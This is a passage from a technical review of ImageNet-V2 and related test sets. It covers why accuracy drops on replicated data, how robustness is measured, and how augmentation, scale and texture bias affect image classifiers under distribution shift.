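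The slope argument would not detect overfitting that inflated every model's old score by the same amount. If tuning had added five points to each score, the line would have the same slope but be five points lower. Ruling this out would take a sample from the original collection kept hidden for years, and Recht and colleagues knew of none. They recommend that the makers of future benchmarks set one aside.

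*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes the small harm from so much reuse to the similarity of the models. If two networks get mostly the same images right, one can be luckier than the other on only a few images, so picking the better one adds little luck to the score. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that a test with many classes is harder to overfit. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one in a two-class test but leaves 999 possibilities in a 1,000-class test. Reuse also did little harm on the competition site Kaggle. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a study of the site in which the ranking on public test data predicted the ranking on hidden data well, even in contests with thousands of teams.

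### Three sets from one pool

If the new images are harder, the way people chose them must have made them so. Recht and colleagues tested this by drawing two more sets of 10,000 images from the same candidates. For one, they took images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For the other, they took the ten images per class that workers ticked most often. They reviewed all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels.

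| How the images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched to the old set's frequencies (the standard V2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Ten most often ticked per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

The changes are averages over the models, compared with the original validation set. All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs from the same searches, but average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. That gap is as large as the range of scores among the convolutional networks that Recht and colleagues tested, excluding AlexNet and some small networks built to match it. They say one could build an even harder set from images that more than half of the workers selected.

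The old validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, but models did 3.2 points worse on new images with an average of 0.85. If selection frequency measures difficulty, the new images should have been clearly easier.

### Lucky votes

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of what share of people would tick an image, and the errors don't cancel out when researchers use these estimates to pick images.

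They explain the problem with coins. One pile has coins that always land heads, and another has fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that landed heads every time as a match for the rigged ones. The two groups have identical recorded flips, but if someone flips them again, the fair coins will land tails about half the time.

Most of the Flickr candidates are mediocre pictures of their class, so if seven of ten workers selected one, the share of all workers who would select it is probably below 70%. The ImageNet images had already been screened years before, so for an ImageNet image with the same votes, that share is probably above 70%. When a Flickr image is matched to an ImageNet image with the same measured frequency, the Flickr image therefore tends to be harder.

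A toy model by Engstrom and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. Let s be an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would tick it. Suppose that s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution among the raw candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution among the ImageNet images. (Beta distributions are a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1, and the mean of Beta(α, β) is α / (α + β).) With α = β = 2, the candidates average 0.500 and the ImageNet images 0.600. Each candidate gets n votes, and the matching accepts candidates so that their vote counts have the same distribution as those of the ImageNet images. The true frequencies of the accepted images then follow the mixture

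n / (n + α + β) × Beta(α + 1, β) + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × Beta(α, β).

With ten votes, the target distribution gets a weight of 10/14 and the raw pool 4/14. The mean is

(10/14) × 0.600 + (4/14) × 0.500 = 0.571,

where the matching was supposed to deliver 0.600.

The difference comes from the acceptance rates. To turn the raw pool into the target, the matching would have to accept images with true frequency s in proportion to 2s. But it uses only the votes, and accepts an image with k votes out of ten in proportion to (k + 2)/7, which averages (10s + 2)/7 for those images. Images with s = 0.2 should get a weight of 0.40 but get 0.57, and images with s = 0.9 should get 1.80 but get 1.57. The matching therefore accepts too many hard images and too few easy ones.

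The shortfall in the true mean doesn't show up in the ten votes used to accept the images, because the accepted images average exactly 0.600 on those votes. With forty votes per image, the true mean would rise to 0.591, and it would reach 0.600 only with infinitely many.

### New votes for the old images

To detect the bias, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes. They showed all of V2 and part of the old validation set to Mechanical Turk workers again, mixed together in the same grids, with 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the V2 images, which had previously been two points ahead.

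Both figures are well above the original 71% and 73%, which suggests that the two surveys differed in more than the number of votes. Engstrom and colleagues paid more, accepted only workers with good records, and filled the grids with a larger share of good images. Since the workers couldn't tell old images from new ones, these changes should have affected both sets alike. The bias also shows up in Recht and colleagues' own votes. When Engstrom and colleagues used five of the votes on each candidate for matching and the rest for checking, the matched images averaged 0.71 on the matching votes and 0.69 on the checking votes. Matching on five votes instead of ten raised the accuracy gap from about 12 points to 14, as expected if noise is the cause.

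To find out how much of the accuracy drop this explains, they estimated what models would score on V2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. The simplest version groups the V2 images by measured frequency, then averages a model's accuracy across the groups, weighting each by how common that frequency is in the old set. With 40 votes per image, this cuts the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies measured from 40 votes are still noisy, so some bias remains. A standard correction, which extrapolates from the effect of leaving out one vote, brings the gap to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies brings it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

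People usually quote the 3.6-point figure, which depends on that last model being about right. The simplest estimate is known to correct too little, and the extrapolation probably does too, so the remaining gap is likely below 4.6 points. All three figures rely on the new votes, because the original data has only ten votes per image, too few to repeat the calculation. Engstrom and colleagues think even 3.6 may be too high, partly because their model leaves out the fact that some workers tick more freely than others, whatever the picture. The old images had also passed two screenings, one by the standards of about 2010 and one by those of the new workers, while the V2 images had passed only the second.

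### What survives the correction

Models still score about 12 points lower on V2 and rank in the same order as before, but the explanation for the drop has changed. V2 turns out to be a harder test than intended, and about two thirds of the drop comes from this extra difficulty. Recht and colleagues had already named small differences in the human annotation as the likely cause, so the correction supports their diagnosis and adds a mechanism.

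The correction does weaken the argument against overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues get a slope of 1.13 ± 0.05 without the correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 with it. Gains on the old test still carry over about one for one, which is evidence against heavy overfitting. But the corrected interval reaches down to 0.92, and at that slope 8% of every gain on the old test would not appear on the new one. All scores could also be inflated by a constant amount, but that inflation and any real shift in the pictures would now have to fit within the 3.6 points.

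Later writers mostly attribute the drop to distribution shift. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) does so, and Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that the models' rankings held even though researchers had plainly violated the rule that models and test images be independent. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) instead treats the drop as evidence that researchers had overfitted their design choices to the test set. That explanation requires the new images to come from the same distribution as the old ones, and the second round of votes is good evidence that they don't.

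### People on both test sets

A test can be harder for models without being harder for people. To find out, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, had five people do the full 1,000-class task on 1,000 images from each set. The usual human baseline for ImageNet, a top-5 error of 5.1%, came from one annotator of Russakovsky and colleagues, who labelled 1,500 images after practising on 500. (A second annotator, with less practice, had an error of 12.0% on 258 images.)

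The five labellers, all members of the research team, trained on validation images outside the test sample, with special drills for dogs, monkeys, insects and other difficult groups. They also wrote a guide of about 400 pages on telling classes apart. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 training images per class. Images from the two sets were shuffled together, and the labellers spent a median of 26 seconds on each.

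The scoring used multi-label accuracy, which is more lenient than top-1 accuracy because it counts any valid answer as correct. Three of the labellers had decided which answers were valid by reviewing every answer that 72 models gave on about 40,000 images.

| | Original images (%) | V2 images (%) | Loss (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| Network trained partly on adversarial examples | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
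| Network pre-trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

(The losses are calculated from unrounded scores.) No person lost as much as one point of accuracy, while every model in the study lost between 5 and 8. Person A was less accurate than the best network on the old images but more accurate on the new ones. The difference between people and models was greatest on the 590 classes of inanimate objects, where the Instagram network fell from 95.0% to 89.1% and person C scored above 99% on both sets.

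With 1,000 images per set, each person's score has a margin of error of one to two points, so the test could have missed a small drop in human accuracy. Persons A, B and C had also seen the test images months earlier, when they reviewed the models' answers, but D and E had not, and their drops were just as small.

This is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that people tick the V2 images less often, because the two measurements involve different tasks. A crowd worker glances through a grid of 48 pictures, usually with no training in the class, and can easily miss a half-hidden or oddly shaped object. A trained labeller with a guide and no time limit can still identify it. The V2 images are probably harder to recognise at a glance, but not for people who look carefully. Better classifiers therefore need not lose accuracy on V2, and Shankar and colleagues conclude that the networks'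 sensitivity to such small shifts is a real weakness.

### Counting every valid label

Models lost 5 to 8 points in the human study, compared with 11 to 14 points in top-1 accuracy, so part of the original drop must consist of valid answers that didn't match the one official label. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that this part is large. They evaluated 315 networks on both sets with multi-label annotations. For the old images they used annotations others had made, and for V2 they used their own, from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). In these annotations, about 48% of V2 images have more than one valid label, compared with about 16% of the old ones.

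The 315 networks lost 6 to 14 points on V2 when only the official label counted as correct, and 0 to 11 points when any valid label did. Under the second rule, 78 networks lost less than one point. Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the scoring rule largely accounts for the reported drop.

Different teams annotated the two sets by different procedures, which weakens the comparison. If the V2 annotators were more generous, models would get more credit on V2 and the gap would shrink for that reason alone. Anzaku and colleagues report that Shankar and colleagues, who labelled samples from both sets themselves, found several valid labels on 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the V2 images, a much smaller difference. The range of 5 to 8 points, where the same people judged the answers on both sets, is therefore the safer estimate of the gap that remains under fair scoring. Anzaku and colleagues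 also compared images with the same number of valid labels, measuring how many of those labels each network ranked at the top, and most networks again did slightly worse on V2.

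## Do robustness methods help beyond what higher accuracy already gives?

Networks lose accuracy on ImageNet-V2 while people lose almost none, so a better method could recover some of that loss. Researchers have tried training on distorted pictures, adversarial examples, and far more data, as well as changing the network's design. More accurate classifiers already tend to score higher on the variants, gaining about 1.11 points on V2 for each extra point on the original test. The question is whether a method raises scores on the variants by more than its accuracy on the original test predicts.

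### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed two numbers to answer it. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of a model f on the standard test and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted test. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model that scores x on the standard test. The effective robustness of f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

On a scatter plot this is the model's height above the trend line, and an ordinary model has a value near zero. Relative robustness compares a model f′, made by applying some method to f, with f itself:

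τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

For example, using the V2 line, β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, a hypothetical model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should reach 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on V2.

| Model | Original test (%) | V2 (%) | Expected on V2 (%) | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 80 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 0 | n/a |
| After method A | 80 | 71.0 | 68.6 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
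| After method B | 74 | 64.0 | 61.9 | +2.1 | −4.6 |
| A larger ordinary network | 85 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 0 | +5.6 |

Method B has nearly the same effective robustness as method A, and its accuracy drops 10 points between the two tests, compared with 11.4 for the starting model. But it is less accurate than the starting model on both tests. The larger network has the highest accuracy on V2 but no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore count a method as useful only if it has both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness, which means higher accuracy than the starting model on the shifted test.

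*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) defines effective robustness differently, as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. This ratio rises with accuracy even for ordinary models. On the V2 line, an ordinary model at 60% has a ratio of 0.77 and one at 80% has 0.86, though both have zero effective robustness in Taori and colleagues' sense. Ponnock notes the conflict and mostly compares models of equal accuracy, which the two definitions rank identically. When accuracies differ, the definitions can give opposite results. Across fifteen of Ponnock's training runs, the ratio rose with the length of training (a correlation of 0.978), while the height above the trend line fell.

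### Stretching the accuracy scale

The straight V2 line can't be right near the ends. It gives a perfect classifier 90.8% on the new images, and it gives a classifier below about 18% a negative accuracy. Taori and colleagues instead fit the line after converting accuracies to the logit scale,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which turns 50% into 0, 60% into 0.41, 90% into 2.20 and 95% into 2.94. The step from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is now longer than the step from 50% to 60%. The baseline β comes from

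logit(β(x)) = a × logit(x) + b,

with a and b fitted to the models. They chose this scale because it gave the best straight lines.

As a rough illustration, the logit line through just AlexNet (56.5% on the original test, 44.0% on V2) and the 152-layer ResNet (78.3% and 67.0%) has a = 0.93 and b = −0.48. For a model at 80% on the original test, it predicts 69.1% on V2, half a point from the ordinary straight line. For a model at 95%, it predicts 90.5%, while the straight line predicts 85.3%.

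The choice of scale affects the measured robustness of the best models, which are usually the ones of interest. EfficientNet-L2, the strongest network that Taori and colleagues tested, scored 88.3% on the original test and 7.5 points less on V2. Their logit fit predicts a loss of 8.6 points, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points. It would be about 3 points against Recht and colleagues' line, which was fitted to untransformed accuracies.

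Miller and colleagues use the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy p with the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. On this scale, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28 and 95% becomes 1.64. Over most of the range, the logit of an accuracy is 1.6 to 1.8 times its probit, so the trend is about equally straight on either scale.

Taori and colleagues fitted the line only to "standard" models, meaning those trained only on the usual 1,000-class training set and without robustness in mind. Including the robust models would have moved the line towards them and reduced their effective robustness.

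### The 204 models

Their testbed evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions, producing about a billion predictions. It was a hundred times larger than earlier testbeds. Seven of the conditions are natural shifts: ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, and two from each of the video sets. Most of the others are image corruptions at five severities, and the rest include adversarial attacks and a stylized test set.

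The main text describes 194 models: 78 standard ones, 86 with some robustness method, and 30 trained on much more data. The appendix, which lists every model, has 88 standard ones. The extra ten seem to be networks the team trained itself, most of them on cut-down versions of ImageNet.

Robustness methods include data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images. Adversarial training finds the tiny pixel change to each training image that most worsens the current network's predictions, then trains the network on the changed image. Other methods change the network's design so that shifting a picture by a pixel or two has less effect on the output.

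On all four tests made of newly collected pictures, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on the shifted test well. The r² of the linear fit, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on the line, was 1.00 for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, 0.95 for single frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 for single frames of YTBB-Robust, which has a rougher class mapping.

Few of the robust models rose far above these lines. Here are some of the results for V2:

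| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on V2 (points) | Average accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | −0.8 | 41.6 |
| ResNet-50, heavy data augmentation (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 75.8 | −0.1 | 58.3 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 62.4 | +0.5 | 32.4 |
| ResNet-50, stylized images only | 60.2 | +1.4 | 39.4 |
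| EfficientNet-B8, clean and adversarial images together (AdvProp) | 85.4 | +0.5 | 71.9 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images (JFT-300M) | 79.2 | −0.2 | 53.5 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2 | +2.1 | 47.3 |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram images | 85.1 | +1.5 | 64.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2, ImageNet and JFT-300M (NoisyStudent) | 88.3 | +1.1 | not reported |

Heavy augmentation raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images by nearly 17 points, but it changed the gap between the model's actual ImageNetV2 accuracy and the level predicted from its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point.

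Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the ones clearly above the line had mostly trained on far more data, and even their gains were small. Two ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, have effective robustness of +1.0 and −0.8 on V2, so a one-point gain is no larger than the variation among models that nobody tried to make robust. The gain for the Instagram-trained network is small but more convincing, because all four sizes of the network were between 1.3 and 1.6 points above the line.

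More training data did not always help. The ResNet-101 in the table was trained on about 300 times as many images as ordinary models and still fell slightly below the line. A network trained on the full ImageNet collection, which has about ten times the usual number of images, scored 84.8% on the original test and fell 1.4 points below the line.

To see whether the number of images matters by itself, Taori and colleagues trained networks on a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the ImageNet training set. They also trained on 500, 250 and 125 of the classes and tested all of these networks on the same 125 classes. With less data, accuracy fell on both the standard and the shifted test sets, but the networks stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies.

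This leaves open why the Instagram models are different. The subsets were all random samples of ImageNet, so they didn't test whether the kind of picture matters. Size may also matter only above some threshold, once a network's accuracy on the original test is near its limit, and subsets of ImageNet might be too small to reach it. The failures of some models trained on 300 million images suggest that variety or label quality matters more than the number of images, but the testbed can't separate these factors because the large datasets differ in many ways.

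### Video frames and adversarial training

The two video sets also test consistency, with acc₁ as accuracy on the anchor frame and acc₂ as accuracy on the worst frame within ten frames of it. Adversarially trained networks did unusually well on this test, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense, since neighbouring frames differ by small changes in many pixels, which is roughly what these networks trained on.

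But these networks, like the invented method B, are less accurate to begin with. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s got so many more anchor frames wrong that their accuracy on the worst frames was also lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's, by 8.5 points on average on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 on YTBB-Robust. Their accuracy drops little between the anchor and its neighbours partly because it starts lower. Of the models trained on more data, only EfficientNet-L2 combined high accuracy with sizeable effective robustness, of 2.4 points on one set and 7.4 on the other.

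Some simple augmentations did well on the single frames of YTBB-Robust. A ResNet-50 trained on images with JPEG compression damage scored 6.3 points higher than the ordinary one and was 5.4 points above the line, but it was slightly below the line on V2. The result could be a quirk of YTBB-Robust, which also has the loosest fit. One possible explanation is that old YouTube clips have a lot of compression damage.

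### The bend in ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and no single line fits the relationship between accuracy on it and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs score close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5% with 200 classes). Above that point, each extra percentage point on ordinary photographs brings at least 8 on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted one line to models below ResNet-50's accuracy and another to models above it. The robustness methods made little difference relative to those lines.

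A method that adds one point of ImageNet accuracy to a network already better than a ResNet-50 will also raise its ImageNet-A accuracy by 8 points or more. In a paper, this ordinary progress is easy to mistake for a breakthrough in robustness. The same one-point gain in a network less accurate than a ResNet-50 could leave its ImageNet-A accuracy unchanged.

Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering a test set with one model doesn't necessarily keep it hard for later models. They give a similar example from language processing, a common-sense test called SWAG whose makers had removed questions that existing models could answer. When SWAG came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

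### From synthetic damage to natural shifts

Adding noise to existing images is much cheaper than collecting and labeling new photographs. If robustness to synthetic damage went along with robustness to natural shifts, researchers could work on synthetic damage and expect progress on natural shifts too. Taori and colleagues tested this by measuring how each non-standard model's effective robustness on one kind of shift correlated with its effective robustness on the other. The correlation with effective robustness on V2 was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

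Their appendix repeats the calculation for every pair of shifts (with slightly different figures for V2):

| Synthetic shift | V2 | ObjectNet | Video, single frames | Video, worst frame | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Average over adversarial attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| Stylized images | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
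| Brightness only | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The finding that robustness to corruptions and adversarial attacks transfers little to natural shifts holds for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but not for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the video dataset. There, robustness to corruptions correlates fairly well with robustness on single frames, and robustness to attacks correlates very well with consistency between frames.

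Robustness to brightness changes has a correlation of about 0.5 with robustness on the newly collected photographs in both V2 and ObjectNet, but training on images with altered brightness did not make a ResNet-50 more robust on V2. The model was 0.3 points below the V2 line. Another ResNet-50, trained on images with altered colour saturation, which has a similar correlation, was also 0.3 points below.

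### Where augmentation did help

Hendrycks and colleagues, who built ImageNet-R, wrote partly in reply to an early version of this work. They disputed a general conclusion from it that methods developed on synthetically damaged images can't help with real shifts, and used ImageNet-R's cartoons and sculptures as a counterexample.

"The Many Faces of Robustness" introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training pictures using a network built for another task, such as compressing or sharpening images. It randomly alters the network's weights and internal signals, for example by zeroing or negating some of them, and then passes each picture through. The resulting pictures are distorted but still recognisable, and the classifier trains on them together with the clean ones. AugMix, which combines well with DeepAugment, chains simple edits such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of colours.

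The next table gives accuracies for a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and on ImageNet-R, and the relative robustness calculated from the corresponding error rates.

| Change to the ResNet-50 | Ordinary photographs (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Relative robustness (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.1 | 36.1 | n/a |
| Pre-training on about 10 times as many labelled images | 93.0 | 37.2 | +1.1 |
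| Speckle noise | 91.9 | 37.9 | +1.8 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 | +5.0 |
| Repainting in the style of artworks | 91.1 | 41.5 | +5.4 |
| DeepAugment | 92.5 | 42.2 | +6.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | +10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 74.9 | 31.4 | −4.7 |
| A 152-layer ResNet in its place | 93.2 | 41.3 | +5.2 |

Combining DeepAugment with AugMix helped beyond what higher accuracy gives, because accuracy on ordinary photographs did not change. Adversarial training has the smallest gap between ordinary photographs and ImageNet-R, 43.5 points, but the worst score on ImageNet-R. The 152-layer network, with no robustness method, gained as much as AugMix did. Hendrycks and colleagues count larger models among the things that improve robustness, whereas Taori and colleagues would first ask how much of the network's 5.2-point gain is explained by its better ordinary accuracy. They disagree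 partly about what "robustness" means.

Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R to their testbed and confirmed the main result. With DeepAugment and AugMix, a ResNet-50 was 10.2 points above the line and a larger ResNeXt-101 was 11.2 above it. Among methods other than adversarial training and extra data, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with robustness on ImageNet-R. One family of adversarially trained networks had extra layers that smooth out noise in the internal signals. It was as much as 22.7 points above the line, and 5.7 points better than its starting model in plain accuracy. This conflicts with the −4.7 in the table, so the effect of adversarial training on renditions must depend on how the training is done.

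But the same DeepAugment models had no effective robustness on V2 or ObjectNet.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found limits to robustness methods. They trained classifiers to identify types of business from Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019. A ResNet-50's error rate was 27.2% on similar pictures, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera, about 28% on pictures from earlier years, and 56.7% on pictures from France. None of the augmentations they tested brought the French error below 55%. On clothing photographs where they varied the size, visibility and angle of the garments, every method's score on the shifted images roughly tracked its score on the unshifted ones. Augmentation did help on their naturally blurry photographs.

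This pattern explains most of the disagreement. Augmentation alters texture, sharpness and other fine detail, and it helps when a real shift alters the same things, as in blurry photographs and cartoons. French shopfronts differ in architecture and layout, which smearing or recolouring an image doesn't imitate. V2 differs from the original test mostly in how hard the pictures are, so it's not obvious what an augmentation should imitate. Taori and colleagues' conclusion is right for the test sets they started with but too broad for natural shifts in general.

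### More data and bigger networks

Djolonga and colleagues were more optimistic about scale. Separately from their comparison of 39 models, they trained a ResNet-50 and a triple-width ResNet-101 on 1 to 13 million images for different lengths of time, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Going from the smallest dataset and shortest training to the largest and longest cut the wide network's errors on most of the variants by 20 to 30%. Using the wide network instead of the ResNet-50 cut errors by a further 5 to 20%. Gains were smallest on the YouTube frames. Training for very long on too few images made performance worse.

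These error reductions include whatever the better ImageNet accuracy would have brought anyway. Taori and colleagues' testbed has a network of the same design, pre-trained on the same 21,841-class collection. This is the network at 84.8%, which falls 1.4 points below the V2 line. It therefore has no effective robustness on V2, though a user would still be right to prefer the big network because it gets more shifted images right. However, Djolonga and colleagues report that scaling up improved the shifted scores disproportionately, with only marginal gains on the original test, and that may well hold for variants further from ImageNet than V2.

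A cheaper trick also worked. Networks usually train on random crops, which show objects larger than they appear in a test image. Testing at a higher resolution, with a little retraining to match, raised many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet substantially while barely changing it on ImageNet. Part of what looks like weak object recognition on those two sets is a mismatch in apparent size. (Choosing the best resolution for a variant requires labelled images from it, which a user facing a new shift won't have.)

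Djolonga and colleagues also tested whether more robust models adapt better to new tasks when given 1,000 labelled examples of each. Average robustness had a correlation of 0.73 with average performance on 19 such tasks. The correlation fell to 0.12 after they subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the robustness score.

### Texture and shape

If augmentation helps with cartoons because it disturbs texture, then perhaps ordinary networks rely too much on texture in the first place. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures in which the two cues disagree. They used style transfer to give, say, a cat the skin of an elephant, and made 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and picked a category, with no hint that shape or texture was the right answer. Four networks classified the same pictures. The shape bias is

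shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

which leaves out answers that matched neither cue. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Networks also did badly on silhouettes and line drawings of the same objects, but that is weaker evidence because they had never seen such pictures in training. The conflicting pictures have this problem to a lesser degree, since they look more like ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also used only objects and textures that all four networks recognised when shown separately.

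ResNet-50's bias toward texture does not come from its architecture, since the same network had a shape bias of 81% after training on the repainted images of Stylized-ImageNet. Training on repainted and ordinary images together lowered its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, though none of those corruptions appeared in training. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that shape is more stable because rain or noise distorts an object's texture before its outline.

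Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the bias to the way people prepare training images. Random cropping often cuts off an object's outline, and a ResNet-50 trained on central crops instead had a shape bias of 28.4%, compared with 19.5%. Ordinary photographic distortions raised it further. They added these one at a time, keeping the earlier ones, and measured accuracy on drawings as well:

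| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + larger crops | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + more frequent distortion | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + longer training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Most of the gain on drawings came with the first step, colour distortion, which hardly moved the shape bias. The later steps raised the bias from 26% to 62%, added 2.4 points on drawings, and cost 5.8 points on ordinary photographs. If a preference for shape were what makes a network good at sketches, one would expect the gains to be spread more like the bias itself. (A network that has learned to ignore colour has an obvious advantage on black-and-white drawings, whatever it thinks about shape.)

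Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested the hypothesis more broadly. They collected 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, none of which used outside data. Sharing one architecture removes a weakness of earlier comparisons, where architectural differences could produce both the bias and the robustness. They ran every model on the same machine with the same image processing because they had found that published scores often used inconsistent processing. They then computed rank correlations between shape bias and accuracy on four groups of tests: ordinary ones (including V2), damaged or difficult images, renditions and sketches, and adversarial attacks.

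Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on the ordinary tests. On ImageNet-A, only strongly texture-biased models showed real improvement, although texture bias did not guarantee it. The most texture-biased model, with a shape bias of 0.13, did 10.4% worse there than the best model, which had a shape bias of 0.17. For adversarially trained networks, accuracy on renditions and attacks rose and then fell as shape bias increased, peaking at a shape bias of about 0.5. For the other models, the only correlation was a moderate positive one with accuracy on renditions and sketches.

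Gavrikov and Keuper also tested two other proposed explanations: a preference for coarse or fine detail, and the range of detail sizes a network uses to recognise objects. Neither predicted performance across all four groups. To their surprise, networks that could make some use of very fine detail, which people can hardly see, tended to do better on everything except adversarial attacks.

The strong negative result needs some care because the study of 48 models correlated each bias with accuracy, not with effective robustness. Shape-biased networks score lower on the original test, and the trend line predicts lower scores on the other tests for that reason alone. A bias could therefore add effective robustness and still show a flat or negative correlation with accuracy. The moderate correlation on renditions is consistent with this, and it fits the augmentation results on ImageNet-R. The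 48 models do rule out the stronger hope that making networks see shapes, as people do, would fix their robustness in general. Taori and colleagues found similar evidence in their testbed, where a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted images was 0.6 points above the V2 line, but fell back to the line after fine-tuning on ordinary images raised its accuracy again.

### Changes since 2020

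The largest change came with models trained on captioned web images, beginning with CLIP. On several variants, they were much further above the line than any model trained only on ImageNet. The ImageNet validation set is less clearly in-distribution for these models, and their effective robustness depends on which in-distribution test set is used.

Later work also showed that effective robustness changes during training. Ponnock cites Andreassen and colleagues (2022), who found that pre-trained models gradually lose it during fine-tuning, and Lin and Heckel (2024), who describe OOD accuracy falling late in training while ID accuracy still rises slowly. Two teams can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same method works if they stop training at different times.

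Ponnock's experiments are a small-scale example of this. They use vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compute attention maps that determine how much each patch draws on the others. Earlier work had found that a network trained to copy a good network's attention maps nearly matches a fine-tuned one on the original test but does worse on the variants. Ponnock reproduced that gap on 100 ImageNet classes, using a rule fixed in advance that stopped training once accuracy on the validation images levelled off. The rule stopped runs that differed only in their random starting point as much as 145 epochs apart (an epoch is one pass through the training images). When Ponnock let all three runs finish their full schedule, the gap fell below the threshold set in advance in two of the three, and comparisons at equal accuracy gave the same result.

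Ponnock then changed the attention maps directly, making patches draw on a wider variety of other patches, but robustness did not change detectably. So attention maps, like shape bias, turned out to be a poor way to improve robustness, at least in networks of this size.

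## Why does accuracy on the original test predict accuracy under shift?

Effective robustness is how far a classifier's accuracy under shift lies above a trend line, so it is only meaningful if ordinary classifiers fall on a line. The way ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet were collected doesn't guarantee that they do. Two networks that both score 80% on the original test could be good at different kinds of images, and one could score ten points higher than the other on a new test. On many shifts this hardly ever happens. There are several partial explanations, and each depends on assumptions that fail for some data.

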